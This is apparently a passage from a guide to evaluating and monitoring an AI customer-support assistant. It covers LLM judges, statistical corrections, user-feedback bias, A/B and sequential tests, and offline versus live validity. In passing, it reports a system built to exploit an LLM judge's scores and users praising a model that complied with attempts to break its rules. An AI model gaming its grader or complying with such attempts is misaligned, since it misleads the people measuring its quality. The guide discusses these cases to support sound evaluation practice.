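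Using a judge can make an estimate worse when human labels are scarce, because the team has to use the same few labels to estimate the best weight for the judge's scores. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated that for data that follow a bell curve, the judge helps only if the correlation between human and judge scores exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 labels. Pass/fail labels have a different threshold. They also found that using the same labels to set the weight and make the estimate tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. To fix this, they split the labels in half, use each half to set the weight for the other, and average the two estimates.

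The method can also compare two versions of a product. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses it to compare machine translation systems. The number of human ratings saved depends on how closely the judge's score differences between two outputs for the same input correlate with people's. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the ratings. On six sets of translation data, having both systems translate the same inputs was generally more efficient than giving them different ones. The shop can do this offline, but not with live customers, who each talk to only one version.

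### How many human reviews, and where

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats the human rating as the quantity to estimate and the judge as a cheap aid, whereas teams often use human ratings to justify a judge and then discard them. In the paper's two-stage design, the judge scores every item, and people rate a subset that the team selects with known probabilities. Because the team sets these probabilities, the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly.

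The team first decides how precise the result must be, expressed as the number of human ratings, n*, that would achieve this precision alone. It then needs R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores explain. If the judge scores N items and people rate a random subset, Kim's variance formula gives the number of human reviews as:

n = N(1 − R²) ÷ (N ÷ n* − R²)

If the judge has an R² of 0.7 and scores 2,000 items, a team can match the precision of 200 human ratings with 65 human reviews. If the judge scores only 400 items, the team needs about 92. The team always needs at least n*(1 − R²) reviews, however many items the judge scores, where n is the number of human ratings whose precision it wants to match. In this example, the minimum is 60. The shop's judge has an R² of about 0.33, so matching the precision of 1,000 human ratings would take about 670 reviews.

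Extra judge scores save few human reviews when the judge is weak. At an R² of 0.1 and a target of 100 ratings, doubling the judged items from 200 to 400 reduces the human reviews needed from 95 to 92. At an R² of 0.8, it reduces them from 33 to 25.

Judges often grade some things better than others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models, measured by a version of kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. People should therefore review more of the items whose ratings the judge predicts badly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge has an R² of 0.8 on 500 items and 0.3 on another 500, and the target is again the precision of 200 ratings. The plan with the fewest reviews uses 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. A plan that uses 150 and 45 gives the same precision but takes more than twice as many reviews.

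That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because few teams would concentrate their reviews where the judge is best. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101 reviews by Kim's formula, only seven more than the plan with the fewest reviews. The largest reduction from equal rates that Kim reports is 12.9%, for groups with R² values of 0.8 and 0.1, and the reduction is barely 2% for values of 0.6 and 0.3. The formula also assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups. If policy errors are more common in conversations about refunds than in those about delivery, the shop has another reason to review more of the refund conversations.

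When the rates differ, each review must be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the shop reviews one refund conversation in 50 and one delivery conversation in 200, each delivery review represents four times as many conversations as a refund review, so a simple average would give refund problems too much weight.

These numbers come from formulas, and Kim did not test the design on a real product. R² has to be estimated in a pilot study, and overestimating it leads to too few reviews, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. (*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software for similar calculations.) The design also treats human ratings as correct, so it can't help when raters are inconsistent.

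### Can model judgements replace people?

*Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), by Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft, describes how Bing used language models to grade search results at a very large scale. Bing had previously relied mostly on outside workers, who had to guess what searchers wanted. The researchers instead collected careful feedback from real searchers and developed prompts that made a language model agree with it. The model's labels were more accurate than the outside workers' and cost a fraction as much. But on public test data, the model's kappa with human assessors varied between about 0.5 and 0.7 across simple rewordings of one prompt, so each new wording needs its own validation.

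*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes how Pinterest uses model labels to measure the relevance of search results in A/B tests. On a five-level scale, the model's grade matched the human grade about 74% of the time and was within one level about 92% of the time. Cheap labels let Pinterest grade results for many more queries and choose the queries more efficiently. The smallest change in relevance that an experiment could reliably detect fell from between 1.3% and 1.5% to 0.25% or less. The measurement became less noisy, but a larger sample does not correct bias. If the model systematically favours one kind of result, grading more queries will make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

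Upadhyay and colleagues compared model judgements with fully manual ones for 77 entries from 19 teams in the 2024 TREC evaluation of search systems. Both sets of judgements ranked the systems in a similar order, and the researchers concluded that model judgements could fully replace human ones for this purpose.

Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz argued in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) that ranking existing systems correctly is not enough if researchers will use the same test to develop future systems. To demonstrate the risk, they entered a system designed to exploit a language model's judgements. It ranked much higher when the model judged it than when human assessors did. They also pointed out that language models tend to favour their own output. If a search system and its judge use the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and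 the score will not reveal them.

One answer to this circularity is to check the judge against human ratings instead of letting it define quality. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* defends its judge this way and reports the judge's remaining errors. Another answer is to give the model a smaller role. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero and Parapar (2026) kept the existing user feedback and used a model only to judge recommendations that had none, which standard tests count as failures.

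Clarke and Dietz's objection is convincing against a judge that no one checks. It applies to the shop even though nobody there wants to cheat, because developers who revise the assistant until the judge gives it high scores may learn only what raises those scores. The Bing and Pinterest results support the more limited claim that a model can produce most of the labels if people keep measuring its errors.

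### When calibration expires

A judge's error rates are specific to that judge, the product it grades and the mix of traffic. If the judge changes, for example because its supplier updates the model, the shop can recalculate the rates by running the new judge on the old labelled traces, without collecting new human ratings.

A change in the product requires new ratings, because the judge may be better at grading one version's answers than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges graded answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's real accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judges' raw scores put it 11.5 and 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 22 and 33 points lower with intervals that excluded zero. The judges could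 hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

Fiedler recommends measuring the judges' error rates separately for each version before sharing a correction between them. A clear difference is a reason not to share, but sharing can still be unsafe when no clear difference appears. On mathematics questions, the judges' error rates did not clearly differ between the models, whose real accuracies were almost equal, but the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

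A change in traffic can also change the judge's error rates. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* was wrong on 2.3% of cases from a film catalogue, 7.5% from Yelp and 21.8% from Amazon. Suppose the shop starts selling furniture, which has different return rules, and the judge's overall false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 7%. The judge will flag 9.9% of conversations instead of 8%. The old correction will then give a failure rate of 5.8%, so the assistant will seem to have got much worse when it hasn't changed.

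If only the share of failures changes, the judge's two error rates remain valid, but an old average gap does not. Suppose a faulty policy page causes 20% of conversations to fail. The judge will flag 22%, and the error-rate correction will bring the estimate back to 20%. Adding last month's average gap of about −4.5 points would instead give 17.5%. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs labels from the same period as the traffic it describes.

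The shop can detect all these changes by having people who can't see the judge's verdicts rate a random sample of live traces every week. In a sample of 300, about 290 traces will be good, and the judge should flag about 14 of those. If it flags 30 of the good traces, its false-alarm rate has almost certainly risen. The sample also provides the current labels that prediction-powered inference needs. With four weeks of ratings and the best weight, the shop could use that method to estimate the failure rate to within about 0.9 points.

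The weekly sample takes much longer to reveal that the judge has started missing more failures, because it will contain only about ten. The judge should catch nine of them. If its detection rate fell to 70%, it would catch seven, and the shop couldn't distinguish this from chance for several weeks. The shop can get an earlier warning by running the judge on failures it finds in other ways, such as through complaints. Husain and Shankar also recommend a fresh review of at least 100 traces after any significant change to the product, and typically every two to four weeks.

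When the judge and the raters disagree more over time, the raters' standards may have shifted. Before changing the judge, the shop should mix some old traces into the weekly sample and check whether the raters still give them the same labels.

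## Measuring quality on live traffic

A calibrated judge lets the shop score live conversations every day, but the scores alone don't show what caused a change. Suppose 10% of refund conversations fail and only 1% of delivery conversations do. In December, a fifth of conversations are about refunds and the rest are about delivery, so the overall failure rate is 2.8%. In January, when people return presents, half are about refunds, and the rate rises to 5.5%. If the shop released a new version of the assistant on January 2, the release would seem to have nearly doubled the failure rate, even if the new version was as good as the old one.

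Monitoring would show the rise but not the reason for it. An A/B test shows the effect of one change, because both versions get January's customers and random assignment gives them the same mix of questions, apart from chance. But Anthropic points out that an A/B test covers only the changes a team deploys. It would not reveal that the payment system had started timing out, since that affects both groups. The shop therefore needs monitoring all the time, and an A/B test when it wants to know whether a change helped.

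### A monitoring pipeline

A typical pipeline has six steps:

1. The software records a trace of each conversation, labelled with the versions of the model, prompt and returns policy in use.
2. Code checks every trace for problems such as tool errors, slow replies and promised refunds that are missing from the database.
3. An LLM judge scores some or all of the traces. *AI Evals* suggests running cheap checks on everything and an expensive judge on a nightly sample.
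4. The software attaches user signals, including late ones such as the customer's return to ask about the kettle refund.
5. The team breaks the results down by version and by group, for example by language, topic or length of conversation.
6. The software alerts someone when a measure leaves its normal range.

Recording traces is becoming easier. Smith (2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October that lets developers send traces from Claude to the monitoring tools they already use (*Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). The traces use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records.

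A trace needs to include what each tool returned, because the team may not be able to recreate those results later. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tried to evaluate its agent Bits by rerunning live investigations. This failed partly because the systems under investigation had changed and some of the data the agent had used had expired. The shop would have the same problem if it reran the kettle conversation after the payment system had recovered.

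Breaking results down matters because a serious problem in a small group may barely change the average. If 3% of conversations are in Polish and their failure rate jumps from 5% to 40%, the overall rate rises by only about one point. *From traces to experiments*, a Datadog guide by Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva, gives the example of a support agent whose summaries are 89% complete on short threads but 68% on threads of more than 15 messages. Tickets with long threads also reopen at twice the usual rate. A breakdown by topic would also have explained the shop's January rise, since the rates for refunds and delivery had each stayed the same.

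The more measures and subgroups a team monitors, the more false alerts it gets. The shop has about 600 conversations in an average hour, and its judge flags 8% of them, or 48. That number will usually vary between 35 and 61 by chance. If the shop checks ten measures in five languages every hour and sends an alert whenever one is more than two standard deviations above its average, it will get roughly 190 false alerts a week. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts this to about 11. Some problems need no threshold, and somebody should fix even a single case, such as a promised refund that the database check shows doesn't exist.

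For slower measures, *AI Evals* recommends tracking a confidence interval and investigating when its lower end falls below the team's threshold. Suppose the shop wants at least 95% of conversations to pass, and human raters pass 96.5% of a random sample of 300. The interval runs from 94.4% to 98.6%, so the shop should investigate even though the pass rate is above the target. This rule is cautious, and a larger sample would make false alarms less likely.

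### Grading without a reference answer

A live trace has no reference answer because the customer chooses the question, and the right answer may depend on that customer's order, the date and the state of the warehouse. Working out every answer in advance would require doing the same work as the assistant.

Live graders therefore use other evidence. Code can compare two parts of the same trace, such as the promise in the reply and the result from the refund tool. A judge can compare the reply with the policy page the assistant retrieved, but this won't show whether the page is out of date. The shop can also wait to see whether the customer contacts it again. If they don't within a week, the conversation probably solved the problem, but by then the assistant will have had another 100,000 conversations.

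### Blocking a reply or scoring it afterwards

An inline filter checks a reply before the customer sees it and can block it, rewrite it or pass the conversation to a person. An eval usually scores the reply afterwards, so it doesn't change what that customer sees. *AI Evals* calls inline filters guardrails. It recommends keeping them fast and simple and using them for clear, serious failures such as leaked personal data, because customers wait for the filter and notice its mistakes.

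The shop's LLM judge is an example of a good eval that would make a bad filter. When the judge runs after a conversation ends, the shop can correct for its false alarms in the statistics without affecting customers. As a filter, the same judge would interrupt about 4,800 conversations a week that were going well.

A narrow filter could have stopped the false promise about the kettle by checking that the refund tool had reported success before the assistant sent a message confirming the refund. A filter that looks only for the words "your refund" would also wrongly block "we'll send your refund once the kettle arrives". The shop should log everything the filter blocks. Otherwise, monitoring will show no false promises, and the team won't learn that the assistant still writes them.

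### Random and targeted samples

Raters who read 300 random traces will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. The chance that none of the 300 contains it is:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74, or 74%

The shop would need to review about 3,000 random traces to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Finding no failures in 300 traces is weak reassurance, because the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 1,000 failures a week.

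A targeted sample finds rare failures much faster. Suppose 2,000 conversations a week include a tool time-out, and 80 of the week's 100 failures are among them. Reviewers who read 300 of these conversations will find about 12 failures. They can also select conversations by complaints, but *AI Evals* notes that this misses failures that customers don't report.

Only the random sample directly supports an estimate of the overall failure rate. If the shop reviewed 300 conversations with time-outs and 300 others, found 12 failures and reported a rate of 2%, its figure would be 20 times the true rate of 0.1%. It could still use both samples by weighting each group by its share of traffic. Conversations with time-outs make up 2% of traffic and fail 4% of the time, so they contribute 0.08 percentage points. The other 300 would probably contain no failures, which would make the estimate 0.08%, close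 to the true rate. This works because the shop knows how likely each conversation was to be selected, which it doesn't know for traces that engineers picked because they looked odd.

### How many users give feedback, and which ones

Few customers rate their conversations, although their ratings could in principle cover far more conversations than paid reviewers can. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers produced about 36,000 conversation turns but rated only about 200 of them (0.6%), which covered about 2% of conversations.

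For a product as large as the shop's assistant, the bigger problem is which customers leave ratings. Ratings on 2% of conversations would give the shop 2,000 a week, which would be plenty if they came from a random sample of customers. Suppose the assistant satisfies 80% of customers, but only 1% of satisfied customers leave a rating, compared with 5% of dissatisfied ones. The shop will get 800 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 44%. If it then makes the thumbs-up button more prominent and twice as many satisfied customers press it, approval will rise to 62%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

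Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to correct for this. They took a public set of answers scored by GPT-4, treated the scores as the truth, and simulated users who were more likely to rate bad answers and answers on certain topics. The simple average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 points. Their method groups conversations by topic and estimates how likely people are to respond in each group. With rough prior information about response rates, its estimates were off by 4 to 13 points. Without it, the versions they tested were off by 22 to 33 points, because a good product with unusually negative raters can produce the same counts as a worse product with typical raters. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows how large the bias can be but not how large it usually is. A random sample of a few hundred human ratings would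 give the shop a better estimate than the best of these corrections.

The bias doesn't always make a product look worse. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes people's ratings of Claude, about three quarters of which were positive in October and November 2024. The paper warns that raters are self-selected and advises against comparing their rates with those in general traffic, but it describes trends within the ratings as informative. That is reasonable as long as the same kinds of people keep rating and the rating buttons stay in the same place.

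### What users' behaviour reveals

Users also react without pressing anything, but most reactions have more than one explanation:

| Signal | Usual interpretation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thanks | The answer helped | The customer believed a false promise |
| Thumbs-down | The answer was bad | The customer dislikes the returns policy |
| Rephrased question | The assistant misunderstood | The customer has thought of another detail |
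| Abandoned conversation | The customer gave up | The customer had the answer and left |
| Edited draft | The draft was wrong | The editor prefers a different style |
| Accepted code | The code works | The developer hasn't found the bug yet |

Nam and colleagues note that counting accepted suggestions suits tools that complete a line of code, because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. In a chat, there is often nothing to accept, so they had a language model judge the sentiment of each message that followed a reply. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the number of turns that had ratings. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The model's labels matched human readers' labels in 75% of the turns they checked. At first the model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added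 a step that removed them.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that users often give feedback, if rephrasing, corrections and requests for clarification count. The study labelled every turn in 109 conversations from two public collections. More than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, detected only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. A newer model would probably do better, but the shop would still have to validate it. Praise could also be a bad sign. In one collection, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its rules, and users encouraged it when it complied.

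Some systems combine several signals. *TRACE* (2026) multiplies the weight of each sign of dissatisfaction by the detector's confidence and uses the largest result as the conversation's score. Conversations that score 0.7 or more, or that contain any explicit signal, are sent for further analysis. For example, a clear rephrasing with a weight of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.72, which is enough. Signals with a weight of 0.5 can't reach the threshold, even when there are several, because the system doesn't add scores together. *TRACE* also treats abruptly ending a session as an explicit signal of dissatisfaction, which would be a poor assumption for a support assistant.

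No single behaviour is likely to be a good substitute for asking users for a rating. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) analysed 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through recipes and DIY tasks. None of 39 conversation features correlated strongly with the user's rating. Outside annotators who read the conversations afterwards weren't a good substitute either. They agreed with each other on 80% of conversations (kappa 0.59) but with the users on only 61% (kappa 0.22).

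What users write is often more useful than whether they seem pleased. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into good answers and asked models to improve them, with or without simulated user feedback about the error. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with feedback and 43% without. A larger one fixed 96% with feedback and 86% without. In the cases where the larger model fixed the error only with feedback, an LLM judge comparing its two attempts preferred the corrected answer only 55% of the time. A complaint can identify an error that a judge overlooks, so the shop should have a person read some of the conversations that the judge passed but the customer objected to.

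A complaint doesn't always mean that the answer was wrong. In the same study, a model sorted negative feedback from real conversations and labeled only 48% of it as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest was more specific to the user, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan. A person who checked 165 of the model's labels agreed with 86% of them.

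### A/B tests

To find out whether a new version of the assistant resolves more conversations, the shop needs two groups of customers. It could count a conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't contact the shop again about the same order within seven days. The number of conversations it needs in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the current rate and d is the smallest difference the shop wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. To detect a rise in resolved conversations from 80% to 81%, the shop needs 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01² = 25,600 conversations per version, or 51,200 altogether.

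That is about half a week of traffic, but the shop should run the test for at least a full week, since weekend customers may ask different questions. It then has to wait another seven days to see who comes back. Detecting a half-point rise would take four times as many conversations, or about two weeks of traffic. A smaller company with 5,000 conversations a week would need ten weeks to detect even the one-point rise. Interleaving, which greatly reduces the traffic search engines need for their tests, isn't available for conversations.

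The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but one customer may have several. The shop should assign customers, not conversations, to versions, so that the person with the cracked kettle gets the same assistant on the second visit. Datadog's *Experiments*, the manual for its testing tool, describes how the software calculates the assignment from a stable customer ID, so a customer gets the same version on every device. With this method, another conversation with the same customer adds less information than one with a new customer. If every customer had two conversations and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, the shop would need 30% more conversations, or about 33,300 per version.

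### Guardrail metrics

An assistant could resolve more conversations by refunding everyone. To catch such changes, experimenters choose guardrail metrics, which must not get worse while the main measure improves. These are unrelated to the inline filters also called guardrails. Virani and colleagues suggest response time, cost, error rate and a second measure of quality. In one of their examples, a new prompt for long threads has to raise the completeness of summaries from 68% to at least 83%, keep the tone score at 90% or above, and add no more than 10% to the response time of the slowest 5% of replies. Setting these limits in advance prevents a team from explaining away a bad result later. At Bing, where a bug raised revenue by making search results worse, the guardrail had to be a measure of user experience.

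But a test that finds no significant harm on a guardrail metric may have too little data to detect it. Suppose 0.5% of the shop's conversations end in a wrong refund, and the new version raises this to 0.6%. That would mean 100 more wrong refunds a week after a full release. With 25,600 conversations per version, the test has only about a one in three chance of detecting the increase. By the formula above, the shop would need around 80,000 per version. It should therefore check whether the largest increase within the confidence interval would be acceptable.

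### Why looking early causes false alarms

The sample-size formula also assumes that the shop checks the result only once, at the end. Teams like to check every day and stop when the difference becomes significant, which makes a false alarm more likely. If two versions are identical, a single check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to 14% with five evenly spaced checks and 19% with ten. Someone who kept checking forever would eventually find a "significant" difference.

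One solution is to fix the stopping point in advance and stick to it, as Virani and colleagues recommend. But if the new version is making serious mistakes, the shop won't want to wait two weeks. A sequential test lets it check the results as often as it likes.

A simple form of the test works like a series of bets. Suppose the shop gives each version to equal numbers of customers and watches for tool errors. If the two versions are equally reliable, the next error is as likely to come from one as from the other. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each error, bets a third of the money at even odds that it will come from the new version. Each win multiplies the money by 4/3, and each loss by 2/3. If the versions are equally reliable, this is a fair game, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however long the gambler plays. The shop can therefore check after every error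 and stop the test at $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 36 of the first 54 errors come from the new version, the gambler has about $21, and the shop should withdraw the new version.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops more general tests for comparing counts of events, such as errors or successful sign-ins, as they arrive. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix uses sequential tests to monitor new software releases continuously and can stop a release automatically. Netflix's method can also compare more than averages. If the shop's new version answered most customers slightly faster but kept a few waiting for a minute, the average might not change, but comparing all the waiting times could reveal the problem.

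At any given moment, a sequential test gives a wider interval than a test with one planned check, so small differences usually take longer to confirm. A test that stops early also tends to exaggerate the difference, because it is most likely to stop when chance has made the difference look large. The shop could reasonably use sequential tests to catch harm quickly and a fixed sample to measure how much a new version helps.

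### Gradual rollout

Netflix's tests are a form of canary testing, in which a small random group of users gets the new software first. If the new version performs worse than the old one, the company stops the release and returns everyone to the old version. Datadog releases all of its code this way, using feature flags, which are switches that turn a change on for some users without installing new software. The shop might start with 1% of customers, then move to 10% and 50%. The table shows what the shop could learn from one week at each stage if the current version resolves 80% of conversations.

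| Share on the new version | Smallest fall in the resolved rate it would probably detect | Expected cases of a one-in-1,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 points | 1 |
| 10% | 1.2 points | 10 |
| 50% | 0.7 points | 50 |

The 1% stage protects customers from disasters but can't show that the new version is as good as the old one. A one-in-1,000 failure has a 37% chance of not occurring during that week. If no problems appear in the first stage, the shop can therefore continue the rollout, but it should judge the new version on the later stages.

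A gradual rollout is a controlled experiment only if customers are randomly assigned to the new version. If the shop releases it first in Portugal, any difference in results might come from the customers there rather than the new version. The two versions can also affect each other. If the new assistant calls the payment system twice as often and slows it down, customers of both versions will wait longer, so comparing the two won't reveal the delay.

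Data from before a test can make the test shorter. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) used regression adjustment, which removes variation that earlier data can predict, and found that it clearly shortened a canary test of streaming software. The shop could adjust for how often each customer contacted it last year. It must not adjust for anything the assistant might have influenced, such as conversation length, because that could remove part of the effect it wants to measure.

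### Live experiments on agents in 2026

Web companies have run such experiments for many years, but ready-made tools for running them on AI agents are recent. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reported in November that Datadog had added online experiments to its monitoring product for agents, so teams can compare versions of an agent on live traffic instead of relying only on a fixed test set. The feature was still in preview in late November, and customers had to request access.

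According to Datadog's manual, a team can compare versions on estimated cost, the amount of text processed, or a custom quality score, calculated from completed traces. The team can choose sequential, fixed-sample or Bayesian analysis. Having the quality score and the experiment in one tool makes it easy to treat a judge's score as the outcome. If the judge makes different errors on the two versions, random assignment doesn't remove the bias. The shop should also compare the versions on a measure that doesn't depend on the judge, such as repeat contacts or records in the payments database.

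Virani and colleagues advise matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. A small change to a prompt's wording may need only an offline eval and a light check on live traffic. A new model affects every request, so it should get a thorough offline test and a staged rollout. This is sensible for most edits, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, as Commey's experiment showed when a few generic rules ruined one model's citations.

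### Reading private conversations

Traces from a support assistant contain names, addresses and sometimes medical or financial details. The company may not be allowed to keep the traces for long or show them to its engineers, which can slow an investigation when quality drops.

They can also bias the evidence. *Who's in Charge?* used rated conversations to study changes over time because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. That part of the study therefore covered only conversations that users had chosen to rate. The shop will have a similar problem if it reads only the traces of customers who consent.

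*AI Evals* recommends first using real data that the team has permission to inspect, even if there is little of it. If the team lacks permission, people who already have access, such as the shop's support staff, can review the data. The next choice is to remove or alter personal details. Virani and colleagues recommend doing this before storing a conversation for evaluation, but redaction software misses some details and may remove something the grader needs. For instance, if it deletes every date, the grader can't tell whether a return was on time. Invented conversations are the last resort because they are weak evidence of what real customers do.

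Much of the monitoring requires no human reading. Code running inside the shop's own systems can compare promised refunds with the database and report only the totals. The shop can then limit human reading to a small random sample and the cases the code flags.

### Short-term reactions and lasting benefit

Most live measurements record what happens within minutes or days, while the shop cares whether customers stay for years. The link between the two may be weak. Nam and colleagues compared the sentiment of developers' messages over four weeks with whether those developers used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who returned. The developers also worked for the company that made the assistant, so their reasons for coming back may differ from those of ordinary customers.

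A short-term measure can even improve while long-term results get worse. Suppose a new version of the assistant refuses doubtful refund requests so firmly that customers don't argue. Fewer of them will contact the shop again within seven days, so the resolved rate will rise, but some will buy their next kettle from another shop.

The shop could look for this by keeping a random group of customers on the old version for six months after the release and comparing how many in each group buy again. If 40% of customers normally do, detecting a one-point difference would take about 38,400 customers per version, even with groups of equal size. The shop would also have to maintain two assistants, and one group would get the worse one for half a year. That is too much to do for every change to a prompt, but it may be worthwhile for a new model or a stricter refund policy.

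## Whether offline results predict live results

A **release gate** is a rule that sets the results a change must achieve before it reaches users. The shop might release a new version of its assistant only if it passes at least as many test cases as the current one. This rule makes sense only if a version that scores better offline also serves customers better. For that to be true, the test cases must resemble real customer conversations, the grader must reward what customers need, and the assistant must behave the same way in tests as in use.

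The rule can fail if any of these is false. If the suite contains no payment time-outs, a higher score doesn't help predict how the assistant will handle the cracked kettle case. If the grader reads only the reply, it will give the highest score to the version that promises the refund most warmly. If the live assistant can see a customer's past complaints but the test version can't, the two may answer the same question differently.

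### Offline gains and business results

Companies that recommend hotels, films and music compared offline and live results long before chatbots became common. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) reviewed about 150 models in use at the travel site Booking.com. For 23 pairs of models, it compared one model's offline improvement over the other with the change in a business measure in a randomised live test. Larger offline gains did not tend to come with larger business gains; the correlation was −0.1, with a 90% interval from −0.45 to 0.27.

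Booking.com's researchers suggest several reasons why a more accurate model may not improve live results. The model may already have captured most of the available value, so further accuracy adds little. It may also get better at a proxy without improving the real outcome, for example by attracting more clicks on hotels that people don't go on to book. A more accurate model that takes longer to respond could even lose money, which an offline accuracy score would not show. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site for some users, an increase of about 30% in waiting time reduced bookings by more than 0.5%.

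With only 23 pairs, a weak positive correlation is still possible. Companies also seldom give a live test to a model that did badly offline, so the result provides little evidence about whether offline tests catch bad models. Bernardi and colleagues treat offline performance as a health check, which seems right because a poor score is a good reason to stop, while a slightly higher score is only weak evidence that customers will be happier.

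Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019) reported a more favourable result from Spotify in *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*. They used past logs to estimate how well new ways of recommending playlists would do, then compared the estimates with A/B test results. The two correlated well, and the offline estimates were likely to identify the best candidates for live testing.

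The logs needed correcting first, because users can only react to what the old system showed them. If the old system chose partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice, a team can reweight the outcomes:

estimate = (1 ÷ n) Σ outcomeᵢ × (new probabilityᵢ ÷ old probabilityᵢ)

Suppose the shop's help centre randomly puts one of two pages at the top when someone searches for a broken kettle. It shows the general returns policy to 800 visitors and the damaged-items page to 200. The policy solves the problem for 240 visitors and the damaged-items page for 120, an overall success rate of 36%. A new version would show the damaged-items page 90% of the time instead of 20%, so each success with that page counts 4.5 times and each success with the policy counts 0.125 times. The new version's estimated success rate is (120 × 4.5 + 240 × 0.125) ÷ 1,000, or 57%.

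Large weights make the estimate unstable because a few visits can dominate it, so the Spotify researchers also tried methods that cap the weights. Weighting can't assess a page that the old version never showed. It therefore can't be used for the assistant's written replies, because the old version had almost no chance of producing the exact words the new one would write.

The difference between the two companies' results probably comes largely from what they measured offline. Spotify's estimates used the reactions of real users, the same kind of evidence that its A/B tests collected. Booking.com compared the accuracy of a model's predictions with a business result that those predictions affected only indirectly. Bernardi and colleagues also found a correlation where the offline measure was almost the same as the business measure.

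### Choosing a proxy metric from past A/B tests

A team that has run enough A/B tests can check which quick measurements predict the slower outcomes it cares about. Across its past tests, it compares each change's effect on the quick measurements with its effect on those outcomes. Suppose the shop followed customers for six months after each of five tests. The table gives the effect of each change in percentage points.

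| Change tested | Judge's pass rate | Resolved conversations | Customers who bought again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | +3.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Warmer tone | +2.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Faster refunds | +0.5 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| More handovers to staff | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Longer apologies | +4.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The resolved rate moved in the same direction as repeat purchases in four of the five tests, and the tests' effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.94. The judge's pass rate moved in the same direction as repeat purchases in only two tests, with a correlation of −0.45. The shop should prefer the resolved rate, although it would need dozens of tests to be confident. It could add a column for its offline suite in the same way to check whether its release gate predicts live results.

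The comparison has to be between tests, not between customers. If customers whose problems are resolved buy more, that may be because their problems were simpler rather than because resolving more conversations brings people back.

Chance can also make a poor proxy look good. If the group with the new version happens to have more loyal customers, both its resolved rate and its repeat purchases will be higher, even if the change had no effect. One remedy is to split each test's customers randomly into two halves, then measure the proxy in one and repeat purchases in the other. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues instead estimate the noise and remove it statistically in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023). They also found that the best proxy depends on the size of the new experiment, because a small test needs a less noisy measure.

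A proxy that predicts the outcome perfectly is still useless if it is as slow or noisy as the outcome. In *Pareto optimal proxy metrics*, Richardson, Zito and colleagues (2023) searched for combinations of measures that balance accuracy against sensitivity. Using experiments from a large recommendation system, they found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the main long-term measure and consistently moved in the same direction.

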